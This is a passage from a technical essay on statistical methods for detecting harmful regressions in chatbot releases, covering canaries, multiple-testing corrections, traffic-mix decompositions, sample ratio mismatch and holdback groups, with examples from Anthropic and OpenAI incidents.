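which gives the last column of the table and flags the same three behaviors. The advantage is in the guarantee. The ordinary procedure needs p-values that are independent or positively related, whereas Wang and Ramdas proved that e-BH works under any kind of dependence. This matters for a language model because some behaviors pull against each other. A version that refuses more often may give less dangerous advice and also turn away more harmless requests.

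With continuous checking, e-BH can withdraw a flag it has already raised. With two behaviors and a 5% limit, it flags both if both scores reach 20, but to flag only one, it needs a score of 40. If both scores are 25 on Monday, it flags both. If one drops to 15 on Tuesday, it flags neither, although the other score hasn't changed. Using each behavior's highest score so far would keep flags in place, but it can push the false discovery rate above its limit. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, constructed a case in which the rate reached about 1.08 times the limit. They restore the guarantee by shrinking the highest scores, which considerably reduces power. One of their formulas takes the square root of the score and subtracts 1, so a score of 400 counts as only 19.

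The other complication is that data on one behavior can help predict later data on another. Suppose people who ask about weapons also tend to ask about drugs, and by chance more of them are in the canary group. Early weapons events would reveal this imbalance, and the next drug event would then be more likely to come from the canary even if the versions were equally harmful. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that e-BH can lose its guarantee in such cases if the team uses all the scores together to decide when to stop. e-BH keeps the guarantee if each score is still a fair bet given the past data on every behavior.

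Bonferroni has neither problem, because Ville's inequality separately limits each score's chance of ever reaching its threshold. It also delays alarms less than one might expect. For the bet on a doubling with equal groups, an alarm takes an average of 53 harmful conversations when tracking a single behavior, about 81 when tracking five and 122 when tracking 50.

Bonferroni therefore seems better for a short list of severe harms, where any alarm stops the release. For a long list of quality metrics, such as tone and formatting, e-BH is reasonable because a false alarm leads only to an investigation. The developer should keep the two lists separate. If e-BH were applied to a combined list of 50, a severe harm would need a score of 1,000 instead of 100 to raise an alarm on its own. If 19 quality metrics had scored higher, it would need only 50, which makes a false alarm about it more likely.

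Schultzberg would use Bonferroni more widely, at least for deciding whether a product change has succeeded. Most such changes have no effect, so many of the extra discoveries made by controlling the false discovery rate instead are false. That looser rule also added little power in the simulation when few metrics had changed. When all eight had changed, it detected at least one effect in 83% of runs, against 78% for Bonferroni, but when only one had changed, its advantage was under one percentage point. It is more useful for a new model that shifts many behaviors at once than for a small prompt edit.

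### Stopping a release and approving one

These corrections apply to alarms that stop a release. Approving a release may require the new version to pass a non-inferiority test on every metric. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) proves that these tests need no correction for false passes. A version that is too harmful on one metric can be approved only if it passes that metric's test by mistake, and requiring it to pass the other tests too can only lower its chance of approval.

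When a release must pass many tests, even a good version is likely to fail at least one. If each of 50 independent tests has an 80% chance of passing a harmless version, all 50 will pass it about once in 70,000 releases. For an 80% chance overall, each test needs 99.6% power. With a margin of 50%, the running example would then need about 870,000 canary conversations instead of 326,000. A developer with less traffic has to run fewer tests or accept wider margins.

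### Regressions confined to one group

Suppose a harm doubles for speakers of one language, who account for 2% of traffic, and stays the same for everyone else. If the old harm rate was equal in all groups, the overall rate rises by only 2%, from 1.00 to 1.02 per 10,000 in the running example. More generally, the overall rise is

$$w\,(r-1),$$

where $r$ is the ratio of the new harm rate to the old one within the group and $w$ is the group's share of all harmful conversations before the release. If the group's old rate was ten times everyone else's, $w$ is about 17%, so the overall rate rises by 17%.

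The table applies the earlier formula for a known old rate to a hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day, a 10% canary, and 50 groups of equal size.

| What the developer tests | Canary conversations needed | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm rate | 156 million | 156 |
| The affected group alone | 4 million | 4 |
| All 50 groups separately, with Bonferroni | 9 million | 9 |

Even after correcting for 50 tests, the developer finds the regression 17 times sooner by testing each group separately. But the developer has to choose the groups in advance, because searching the results for the worst-looking group amounts to running many tests. It is also safer to define the groups by something the new version can't change, such as language or device.

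A more specific metric can reveal a diluted fault too. In autumn 2025, users complained that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had got worse, but overall product metrics did not show this. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's investigation found several small problems and no large one. One bug, which made the model switch languages mid-sentence, affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. That would barely move an average satisfaction score, but a count of replies that switch languages would probably have jumped, since such replies are normally very rare. The team also ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slightly worse results on some older machines, which it then removed.

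Averaging over behaviors can hide regressions because an improvement in one behavior can offset a decline in another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that, on difficult prompts, the share of acceptable answers for nonviolent crime rose from 83.2% with GPT-5.2 Instant to 92.1% with GPT-5.3 Instant, while the share for sexual content fell from 92.6% to 86.6%.

The *Alteron* pilot measured this effect in small text classifiers. The tool makes a harmless change to an input, such as adding spaces, and checks whether the classifier still gives the same label. It compares two versions of a classifier only on inputs that both labeled correctly before the change. After one model was retrained, its accuracy on the original inputs rose from 46% to 73%, but the share of labels that stayed the same when spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%. With 7,513 inputs, chance can't explain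 a fall that large. All 16 regressions that Alteron flagged involved superficial changes like added spaces, and none involved changes designed for a particular task, such as inserting a negation. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, caused the most regressions.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The table shows how Anthropic's three faulty changes to Claude Code, described earlier, overlapped.

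| Change | Active in 2026 | Sessions affected | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Those left on the default setting, as most users did | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Those resumed after more than an hour idle | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limits on the length of responses | April 16 to April 20 | Those using the new system prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

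Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API had none of these problems. Some Claude Code users had two at once in late March and early April, while up-to-date copies of the product had none from April 10 to April 16. Average quality would therefore have fallen, recovered and fallen again. This would have looked much like the normal variation in user feedback, which had already made the complaints hard to interpret when Anthropic began investigating in early March.

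Internal use didn't settle whether there was a regression, partly because many employees were running builds that differed from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the idle-session bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause.

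Stella Laurenzo, a user, analyzed 6,852 session files. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that she found Claude doing less research before it edited code. This kind of metric is useful because it describes how the agent works and doesn't depend on user complaints.

When Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, only one of a broad set of evaluations showed the 3% drop that led it to withdraw the response limits. A single bad result among many could easily be a false alarm, but this one appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. With 50 independent evaluations at the 5% level, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm for both models is about 12%, compared with 92% for one model. Anthropic's decision to remove the limits immediately was reasonable, since a prompt edit is easy to reverse.

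Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more employees use the public build. Along with gradual rollouts, it has promised soak periods, in which a change stays at a limited stage for some time before going further. A soak period gives a fault like the idle-session bug time to appear, but the team would still need separate figures for resumed sessions.

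### Small losses over many releases

Alteron compares each candidate with the last accepted version, and once a candidate is accepted, it becomes the next baseline. Most canaries work this way too. If ten successive releases each raise the harm rate by 5%, and 5% is the tolerance margin, every one of them is acceptable, yet the total rise is

$$1.05^{10} - 1 \approx 63\%.$$

For rare harms the margin usually has to be wider, which makes the worst case far more serious. Ten releases that each increased a harm's rate by the full 50% margin would make it 58 times as common. Chance alone is unlikely to push every release in the same direction, but a constant pressure, such as training that rewards users' approval, could.

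Medical researchers call this "bio-creep". *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior treatment becomes the control for the next trial, so that treatments gradually get worse. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* proposes addressing this by basing the margin partly on the original drug's trials against a placebo.

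A developer can do something similar by comparing each release with a fixed older version as well as with the previous one. The comparison with the older version also needs much less data to detect accumulated changes. In the running example, detecting a single 5% rise takes about 25 million canary conversations, while detecting the accumulated 63% rise takes about 190,000.

OpenAI's published scores show why the second comparison is needed. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports results on difficult prompts about sexual content involving minors. The share of acceptable answers was 92.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant, then 90.8%, 84.5% and 81.0% for the next three versions. OpenAI tested the newest model only against its predecessor and found no statistically significant difference, but unacceptable answers rose from 7.6% to 19% over the whole series. OpenAI ran these tests without ChatGPT's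 additional safeguards, and scores on its difficult prompts do not measure rates in ordinary use.

The scores then recovered to 99.1% for a May update of GPT-5.5 Instant, but fell to 93.9% for a June update and 92.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Sol was not significantly different from the June update, but it gave unacceptable answers almost nine times as often as the May update. Part of that gap may be luck, because the best-scoring of several versions has often had a favorable test. A developer should test the May update again on new prompts before using it as a fixed reference.

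To compare a new version with an older one, the developer has to keep an exact copy of the older version and run both with the same prompts and grader. The older version's published score is not enough, because OpenAI warns that its graders, prompts and policies change over time, and it sometimes updates the models themselves. In the March system card, acceptable answers about graphic violence fell from 85.2% with GPT-5.2 Instant to 78.1% with GPT-5.3 Instant. In the May card, the corresponding scores rose from 76.6% to 86.7%. It is usually best to run the comparison in an offline test or a shadow run, since live users of an old version would miss later safety fixes.

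Eventually the old version becomes impractical to run, and the developer has to choose a new reference. Any regression up to then should still count against the total allowance. If the developer allowed a 20% rise over the original version and the new reference is already 8% above it, later releases can rise only about 11% above the new reference.

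## Separating a worse model from a changed mix of traffic

A harm rate can rise even if the model stays exactly the same. Suppose a chatbot does some harmful thing in 20 of every 10,000 conversations in which people want emotional support, and in 1 of every 10,000 of the rest. In the week before a release, emotional-support conversations make up 5% of traffic, so the overall harm rate is

$$0.05 \times 20 + 0.95 \times 1 = 1.95 \text{ per } 10{,}000.$$

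In the week after the release, their share rises to 10%, perhaps because the holidays have begun. The overall rate rises 49% to 2.90 per 10,000, although the new version handles each kind of conversation as the old one did. A developer who compared the two weeks might roll back a harmless release, and the rate would stay high.

### Splitting the change in two

Demographers have long had the same problem with death rates. A country with many old people can have a higher death rate than its neighbor even if people of every age are less likely to die there. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula that splits such a difference into two parts. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version for wage gaps in 1973, so the method often goes by all three names. For harm rates it is

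$$R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{old}} = \underbrace{\sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,p_g}_{\text{mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_g w'_g\,(p'_g - p_g)}_{\text{behavior}},$$

where $w_g$ and $w'_g$ are the shares of traffic that kind of conversation $g$ had before and after the release, and $p_g$ and $p'_g$ are the harm rates of the old and new versions in it.

In the example, the mix part is $0.05 \times 20 - 0.05 \times 1 = 0.95$ per 10,000, which is the whole increase, so the behavior part is zero. If the new version is also worse at emotional support, with a harm rate of 24 instead of 20, the overall rate is 3.30, an increase of 1.35. The mix part is still 0.95, and the behavior part is $0.10 \times 4 = 0.40$.

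This formula uses the old harm rates for the mix part and the new shares for the behavior part. The reverse is equally legitimate and gives a mix part of 1.15 and a behavior part of 0.20. Both versions add up to 1.35, but the model is responsible for 30% of the increase in the first and 15% in the second.

The two versions can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model got worse. Suppose the new model lowers the harm rate from 20 to 14 in emotional-support conversations but raises it from 1 to 1.5 in all other conversations.

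| Version of the formula | Mix part | Behavior part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old harm rates, new shares | +0.95 | −0.15 | +0.80 |
| New harm rates, old shares | +0.63 | +0.18 | +0.80 |

The new version is safer than the old one on this week's traffic and more harmful on last week's.

Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in hospital data. They compared the death rates of men and women in intensive care in 139 subsets of patients, and asked how much of each gap came from the patients' condition on admission. At least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression, and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained transformer. Many of these reversals could be noise, since only 2 and 19 respectively were statistically significant at the 5% level. But they also show that more data and a correct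 model don't always remove the problem, and they recommend reporting both directions. For a release decision, the new traffic shares seem more useful, because the new version will serve that traffic. If the signs disagree, the developer should look at each kind of conversation separately.

The behavior part also includes any change that the categories don't capture, which is why economists call it "unexplained." For example, if people seeking emotional support were more desperate in the second week, the harm rate in those conversations could rise with no change in the model.

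Sampling error is another difficulty. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), which covers the same kind of split for model accuracy, notes that many methods give no confidence intervals. If the chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a week, the rise from 20 to 24 is calculated from about 10 harmful emotional-support conversations in the first week and 24 in the second. The standard error of the rise is about 8 per 10,000, twice the rise itself.

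### What a randomized control group removes

In a canary, both groups cover the same week. If the share of emotional-support conversations doubles over the holidays, it doubles in both groups, and both harm rates rise from 1.95 to 2.90. The difference stays at zero, and the developer doesn't need to classify conversations by topic or even know that the traffic changed. Random assignment also evens out the effects of other product launches and competitors' moves, as Xia and colleagues point out.

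Chance still leaves the two groups with slightly different mixes, but this hardly matters for a rare harm. In a canary of 10,000 conversations, the share that concern emotional support is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points, which changes the expected number of harmful conversations by 0.04. The actual number varies by about 1.4 either way. Adjusting a properly randomized canary for topic would therefore reduce the variance of its harm rate by less than 0.1%.

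This protection can fail if the developer adds up the data carelessly, loses some of it, or lets users choose their version. If the new version changes how people use the product, the protection also covers less than it seems to.

### Adding up a ramp

In a ramp, the canary's share of traffic grows in stages. Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations a day and gives the new version 1% of them on Friday and 50% on Saturday. Both versions have a harm rate of 1 per 1,000 on Friday and 2 per 1,000 on Saturday.

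| | Canary: harmful / all | Canary rate per 1,000 | Control: harmful / all | Control rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 1 / 1,000 | 1.00 | 99 / 99,000 | 1.00 |
| Saturday | 100 / 50,000 | 2.00 | 100 / 50,000 | 2.00 |
| Both days | 101 / 51,000 | 1.98 | 199 / 149,000 | 1.34 |

Saturday supplied 98% of the canary's conversations but only a third of the control group's. The totals, in which the canary looks 48% worse, therefore mostly compare a risky Saturday with a safe day.

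This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined data. If the new version had been 20% safer on both days, it would still have looked 19% worse in the totals. The error can also hide a regression. If the two rates had been swapped, making Friday the riskier day, a version that was 50% worse on both days would have looked 8% better. Any dashboard that shows running totals for each version during a ramp will have this problem.

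The analyst can correct for this by comparing the versions within each day and then combining the results. A standard way to do this is the Mantel-Haenszel ratio. For each day, the analyst multiplies the canary's harmful conversations by the control group's share of traffic, and the control group's harmful conversations by the canary's share. Both products are 0.99 on Friday and 50 on Saturday. The analyst then adds up each group's products across the days and divides the canary's sum by the control group's, which gives 50.99/50.99, or 1.

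Comparing by day works only if the split stays the same all day. If the operator expands the canary at noon, the morning and afternoon need to be compared separately. The count test described earlier avoids the error if it uses the canary's share of traffic at the time of each event.

### Users missing from the data

A sample ratio mismatch occurs when the split between groups differs from the planned split by more than chance explains. Lindon and Malek describe two causes. The assignment software can be faulty, as in one published case where an incorrect hash function biased the split. Assignment can also be correct but some users are lost later. One company's data-cleaning code removed users from the treatment group with a probability that depended on their behavior, so the remaining users were no longer comparable with the control group.

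The count test described earlier can check for a mismatch while the canary is running. Suppose the plan is an even split, and after 40,000 assignments the control group has 20,400 users and the canary has 19,600. If the test spreads its stake evenly over all possible splits, the score is about 19, just below the alarm threshold of 20. If it concentrates the stake within a few percentage points of an even split ($a = b = 1{,}250$ in the earlier formula), the score is about 450. Larger faults are easy to find with either setting. Lindon and Malek simulated three groups with a planned split of 10/40/50 and an actual split of 10/30/60, and the test's p-value was below 5% from the 144th user onward.

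A test of whether users were split between the versions as planned should count assigned users rather than conversations, because a new version can change the number of conversations even when assignment works correctly. If the test detects a mismatch, the developer should find the fault and start again with new data. Reweighting the remaining users to restore the planned split would not help, because nobody knows how the missing users differed.

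A correct traffic split is weak evidence that rare harms are being counted correctly. Suppose the harm rate has doubled to 2 in 10,000, but the logging software drops very long transcripts and so loses half of the canary's harmful conversations. The canary's observed rate is then 1 in 10,000, which hides the regression. Only one canary conversation in 10,000 is missing, so with equal groups it would take about 2.4 billion conversations to detect the mismatch in the split. A better check is to send known harmful test conversations through the logging software for each version and confirm that they all reach the grader.

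### Users who choose the new version

Some products let people pick a model from a menu or sign up for early access. Comparing those who chose the new version with those who didn't has much the same problem as comparing two different weeks, because the mix of traffic can differ as well as the model. Xia and colleagues list early adopters, bloggers, system administrators and developers among the people who typically sign up.

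Suppose emotional-support conversations make up 2% of these users' traffic and 5% of everyone else's. If both versions behaved the same, with the harm rates from the first example, the new version's overall rate would be 1.38 per 10,000 and the old version's 1.95, so the new one would look 29% safer. If the new version were 40% more harmful in both kinds of conversation, the two overall rates would be about the same.

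Randomizing among the volunteers, as Microsoft does within its rings, makes the comparison fair again. If the product has to give people a choice, the developer can randomize who sees the option and compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they accepted. This makes harm harder to detect. If a fifth of the people accept and the harm rate doubles for them, the rate in the whole group rises by only about 20%. In the running example, detecting that would take about 20 times as many conversations as detecting a doubling.

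### When the new version changes how people use it

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but users can then start sending different requests to the new version. This shift is a real effect of the release, so a control group won't remove it, but it makes the harm rate per conversation hard to interpret.

In the next table, each version has 10,000 users for a week. Both versions have the same harm rates as before, 20 per 10,000 in emotional-support conversations and 1 per 10,000 in the rest.

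| Version | Conversations | Emotional-support conversations | Harmful conversations | Harm rate per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100,000 | 5,000 | 19.5 | 1.95 |
| New, if people confide in it more | 105,000 | 10,000 | 29.5 | 2.81 |
| New, if people use it more for routine work | 150,000 | 5,000 | 24.5 | 1.63 |

If people confide in the new version more, harm rises by 44% per conversation and 51% per user. If they give it more routine work, harm rises by 26% per user but falls by 16% per conversation, because the extra harmless conversations dilute the rate.

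It is better to compare the groups by rate per assigned user, because the developer fixed the number of users in each group before the new version could affect it. Everyone assigned to a group should count, including people who tried the new version once and left. Otherwise a version that drives away its most vulnerable users would look safer.

A higher harm rate per user doesn't necessarily mean the release is bad. People who confide in the chatbot more may get a lot of good advice along with the occasional harmful answer, and some of them might otherwise have used a worse product. For a severe harm, it still seems right to treat the increase as a reason to pause, since more people are getting hurt. The harm rates for each kind of conversation can then help identify the cause.

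It is tempting to remove the effect of changed use by comparing only conversations on the same topic or of the same length. This is misleading if the model itself influenced the topic or length. Suppose the new version tends to turn ordinary conversations into emotional ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it does this to 5,000, and their harm rate rises from 1 to 10 per 10,000. Nothing else changes. A grader that labels each conversation's topic at the end would report these results:

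| Topic | Old version: harmful / all | Rate per 10,000 | New version: harmful / all | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 10 / 5,000 | 20 | 15 / 10,000 | 15 |
| Everything else | 9.5 / 95,000 | 1 | 9 / 90,000 | 1 |
| All | 19.5 / 100,000 | 1.95 | 24 / 100,000 | 2.40 |

The new version causes 23% more harm, and its own behavior accounts for the whole increase. Yet it looks 25% safer in emotional-support conversations and no worse in the rest. The 5,000 extra conversations are milder than the usual emotional ones, so they lower the average for that topic.

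The developer can safely adjust for anything recorded before the user saw the new version, such as their language, their past use of the product, or the first message of their first conversation. The topic of their second conversation may already depend on how the first one went.

### Reweighting, and the people it can't cover

If the two groups had different mixes from the start, the developer can stratify by calculating the harm rate for each kind of conversation in each group, then averaging each group's rates using the same mix. Reweighting does the same thing by giving each conversation a weight equal to its kind's share of the target traffic divided by that kind's share of the sample.

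For the volunteers above, an emotional-support conversation gets a weight of 5%/2%, or 2.5, and any other gets 95%/98%, or 0.97. The new version's weighted harm rate is then 1.95 per 10,000, equal to the old version's, as it should be. However, the developer needs about 75% more volunteer conversations than it would from a sample with the right mix, because most of the harm comes from conversations that are scarce in the sample, and counting each of them 2.5 times magnifies their random variation. If emotional support made up only 0.1% of the volunteers' traffic, the weight would be 50 and the developer would need about 26 times as many conversations as with the right mix.

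Reweighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the canary, because the group's weight would have to be infinite. No amount of data from English speakers shows how the new version treats people who write in Tamil. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) notes that when models are trained on reweighted data, the statistical guarantees typically become empty if the original data don't cover the new traffic. The developer can only report results for the groups it observed, and it should add the missing group to the canary before a general release.

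Reweighting also corrects only for characteristics that the developer has recorded. Volunteers may be better than other users at spotting a bad answer, even when they write in the same language about the same topic. A regression formula can adjust for many characteristics at once, but it adds its own assumptions. For example, the original version of the decomposition assumes that each characteristic has a linear effect on the outcome, as *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) explains.

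### Replaying the same prompts

A developer can also run stored prompts through both versions. Both then receive the same mix, so the comparison doesn't need topic labels or weights. As with a shadow run, the results are less reliable after the first reply.

Suppose the old version endorses a user's false belief in 2% of its first replies and the new version does so in 10%. Half of the users whose belief is endorsed then ask for advice on acting on it, and both versions answer such requests with dangerous advice 1 time in 50. With live users, the old version gives dangerous advice in 2 of every 10,000 conversations, and the new version does so in 10 of every 10,000.

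Now the developer replays the old version's conversations and has each version write the reply to the user's second message. Only 1% of these conversations contain a request for advice, because the old version rarely endorsed the belief. Both versions give dangerous advice in 2 of every 10,000 conversations, so the fivefold increase does not show up. Replaying the first messages would have shown endorsements of false beliefs rising from 2% to 10%, but only if the developer was already counting them. A language model could play the user and respond to each version separately, but the result would depend on how realistically the model imitates people in distress.

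Replaying first messages through both versions can help explain a higher harm rate in the canary group. If the new version also produces more harm in the replay, the model has probably got worse at answering the same questions. If the replay shows no difference, the developer should check later turns and whether people have started asking for different things.

### Sequential tests for harmful shifts

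Some monitoring systems raise an alarm whenever the incoming data look different. For a chatbot, this would mean an alarm every time a school term started. Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a test that ignores such changes unless they make the model's results worse.

The test uses labeled data from before deployment to calculate an upper limit on the model's normal error rate. The team then labels live cases as they arrive, and the test calculates a lower limit on the current error rate, using a confidence sequence so that the team can check at any time. The alarm goes off when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus a tolerance margin. In one simulation, 1,000 labeled cases put the upper limit about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate, and the margin was 5 points. The lower limit on the live error rate therefore had to be more than about 7.5 points above the measured rate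 before the alarm went off.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then gave it images that were blurred, had a zigzag drawn across them, or had the digit moved. They ran the test 50 times for each change, with a tolerance of 10%. Only moving the digit was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest change to a person.

This test distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones, but it doesn't show whether a harmful change came from the model or its traffic. In the holiday example, the harm rate really does rise by 49%, so the test would eventually raise an alarm if the margin were smaller than that. When the data keep drifting, the test tracks the average harm rate since monitoring began, so it reacts slowly to late changes. If the harm rate doubled after 30 normal days, the average would be only 3% higher the next day and would take another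 29 days to reach 50% higher. The test also needs true labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses it as a benchmark for a method that needs fewer of them.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) also tries to identify the cause. Its method keeps a set of earlier cases and records the model's prediction error on each. For every new case, it calculates the share of earlier cases with a larger error. If nothing has changed, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Like the tests described earlier, the method bets against this even spread and raises an alarm when its score gets high enough.

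To allow for a changed mix, it gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the current inputs. A second test looks only at the inputs. Together, the two tests suggest a diagnosis:

| Main test | Input test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Alarm | A mild change in the inputs, which the weights have corrected |
| Alarm | Alarm | Inputs too different from the earlier ones for the weights to work |
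| Alarm | No alarm | A change in how outcomes depend on inputs |

Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. More young adult patients would be a mild change, since the tool's training data already include many similar cases. A much older population could be too different from those cases. A new microbe that was especially severe in children would change the outcome for the same kind of patient, and only the main test would raise an alarm.

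In a trial with survey data on medical spending, the mix of cases changed harmlessly after the first 500 of 3,000. An unweighted version of the test raised needless alarms, while the weighted version adapted and did not. In three datasets with a harmful change, the weighted test took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect it at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas.

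A chatbot developer could try this with a grader's severity score as the outcome and the user's first message as the input. It would probably work badly for rare harms, because nearly every conversation would get the same score. The diagnosis also depends on the weights, which a separate model has to estimate. A poor estimate can set off the main test even when the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed. A randomized control group, if available, is a more reliable way to tell the two causes apart.

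### Canaries in drifting traffic

A fair comparison during the canary can still be a poor guide to what happens afterward. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* tested this on 13 streams of tabular data, including airline, weather and insect-sensor records. Eight were real, and the other five were real streams with artificial changes added. A simple model made a prediction for each record and received the right answer 800 records later. When its errors suggested the data had drifted, the system trained a new version and put it through a two-stage canary.

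In the first stage, the new version received 20% of the records until 300 of them had labels. In the second, it received all the records until 600 had labels. The system rolled back if the new version's accuracy was more than 3 percentage points below the old one's. Both versions made predictions for the same records, so a difference in traffic mix could not bias the result. The study repeated each run 30 times with different random choices of records for the first stage.

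The net score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining and other actions. When the penalty for retraining equaled the loss from one wrong prediction, the canary usually lowered the score. Adding it to a system that retrained whenever it detected drift lowered the score on 11 of the 13 streams and raised it on one. Removing it from the full system, which also made rollback impossible, raised the score on 11 streams and lowered it on one. On a stream of forest data, the simpler system with the canary rolled back about 57 times per run, and the canary lowered its score by the equivalent of about 3% of its 581,012 predictions. The canary had rejected many new versions that would have been worth keeping.

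More precise measurement did not solve this. One method of choosing the canary's records more than halved the random error in the accuracy estimate but did not improve the score on the electricity stream. The study concludes that the main limit is how well the canary period represents later traffic. That suggests running a longer canary, but the evidence is mixed. Across four streams, doubling the length of both stages improved the average score about as much as halving it did. The best canary size also varied by stream. Giving the canary 10% of the records instead of 20% gained 12,384 points on one stream and lost 2,945 on another.

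These results are a weak argument against using canaries to detect harmful behavior. The old models were getting worse as the data drifted, so every rejected replacement left a deteriorating model in use, whereas a chatbot's old version usually remains acceptable for a few more weeks. The score also weighted all mistakes equally, but slightly better answers to many routine questions don't make up for one piece of dangerous advice.

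The study does give developers a good reason to record harm rates for each kind of conversation, so that they can recalculate the overall rate when the traffic changes. In the earlier example, the new version lowered the rate from 20 to 14 in emotional-support conversations and raised it from 1 to 1.5 in the rest, so it causes less harm overall whenever emotional support makes up more than about 7.7% of traffic. A canary would show the old version to be less harmful in an ordinary week, when that share is 5%, and the new version to be less harmful during the holidays.

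## Detecting a change when no control group remains

After a full release, everyone uses the new version, so no control group remains. The model's behavior can still get worse, because engineers keep changing its prompts, servers and routing, and some of those changes are never tested in a canary.

### Anthropic's serving bugs of 2025

In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving infrastructure made Claude's answers worse, although the models themselves had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

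| Bug | Began | Effect | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | August 5 | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or made obvious syntax errors in code | September 2 |
| Faulty word selection | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, sometimes discarded the most probable next word | September 4 |

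At first, the routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Routing was "sticky", so someone who reached a wrong server once was likely to reach it again. Some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, so their reports seemed to contradict each other.

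Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback and began investigating only late in the month. The routing bug lasted 30 days before the first fix. In its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped to isolate the bugs.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and deploys them to small canary groups first. It doesn't explain why the canaries missed these bugs, but the routing fault may have been too small at first to detect easily. Suppose a misrouted request was twice as likely as a correctly routed one to get a bad answer. The overall rate of bad answers would then rise by 0.8% at first and by 16% in the worst hour, and detecting the smaller rise would take about 400 times as much traffic as detecting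 the larger one. The load-balancing change also affected how requests reached a model already in use, so a canary comparing two models behind the same load balancer could have had the fault in both groups.

Evaluations had a similar problem. Suppose an evaluation asks 1,000 questions, the model normally gets 80% right, and misrouting a request lowers the chance of a right answer by 20 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.16 points, far less than the standard error of about 1.3 points. If 16% are misrouted, it falls by 3.2 points, which a single run might just detect. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, and that Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes had helped hide the problem.

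The third bug was especially erratic. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. A workaround had hidden the bug since December 2024, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

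Even in the worst hour, 84% of Sonnet 4 requests reached the right servers, so the traffic still contained a useful comparison group. A developer that records which type of server handled each graded conversation can compare the types with each other, much as OpenAI did when it evaluated Codex on each type of hardware. This comparison isn't randomized, but both groups come from the same period.

Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations, promised to run them continuously on its production systems, and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a test finds that kind of bug much more easily than comparing harm rates does, because an answer to an English question should rarely contain Thai. InfoQ quotes a Hacker News commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests (small automatic checks of individual pieces of code) and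 by Anthropic's decision to rely on more evaluations instead.

### Keeping some users on the old version

A developer can preserve a control group by leaving a small random set of users, called a holdback group, on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one.

A holdback protects far fewer people than a canary, because nearly everyone has the new version before the test detects a regression. Suppose the service in the running example holds back 1% of its users, and a later prompt edit doubles the harm rate for everyone else. The holdback group needs about 100,000 conversations, or ten days, to give 80% power. By then the edit has caused about 1,000 extra harmful conversations, compared with about eight if it had gone through a 1% canary. Holding back 10% of users would shorten the wait to about a day and reduce the extra harm to about 100 conversations, but a tenth of users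 would miss the new version's improvements.

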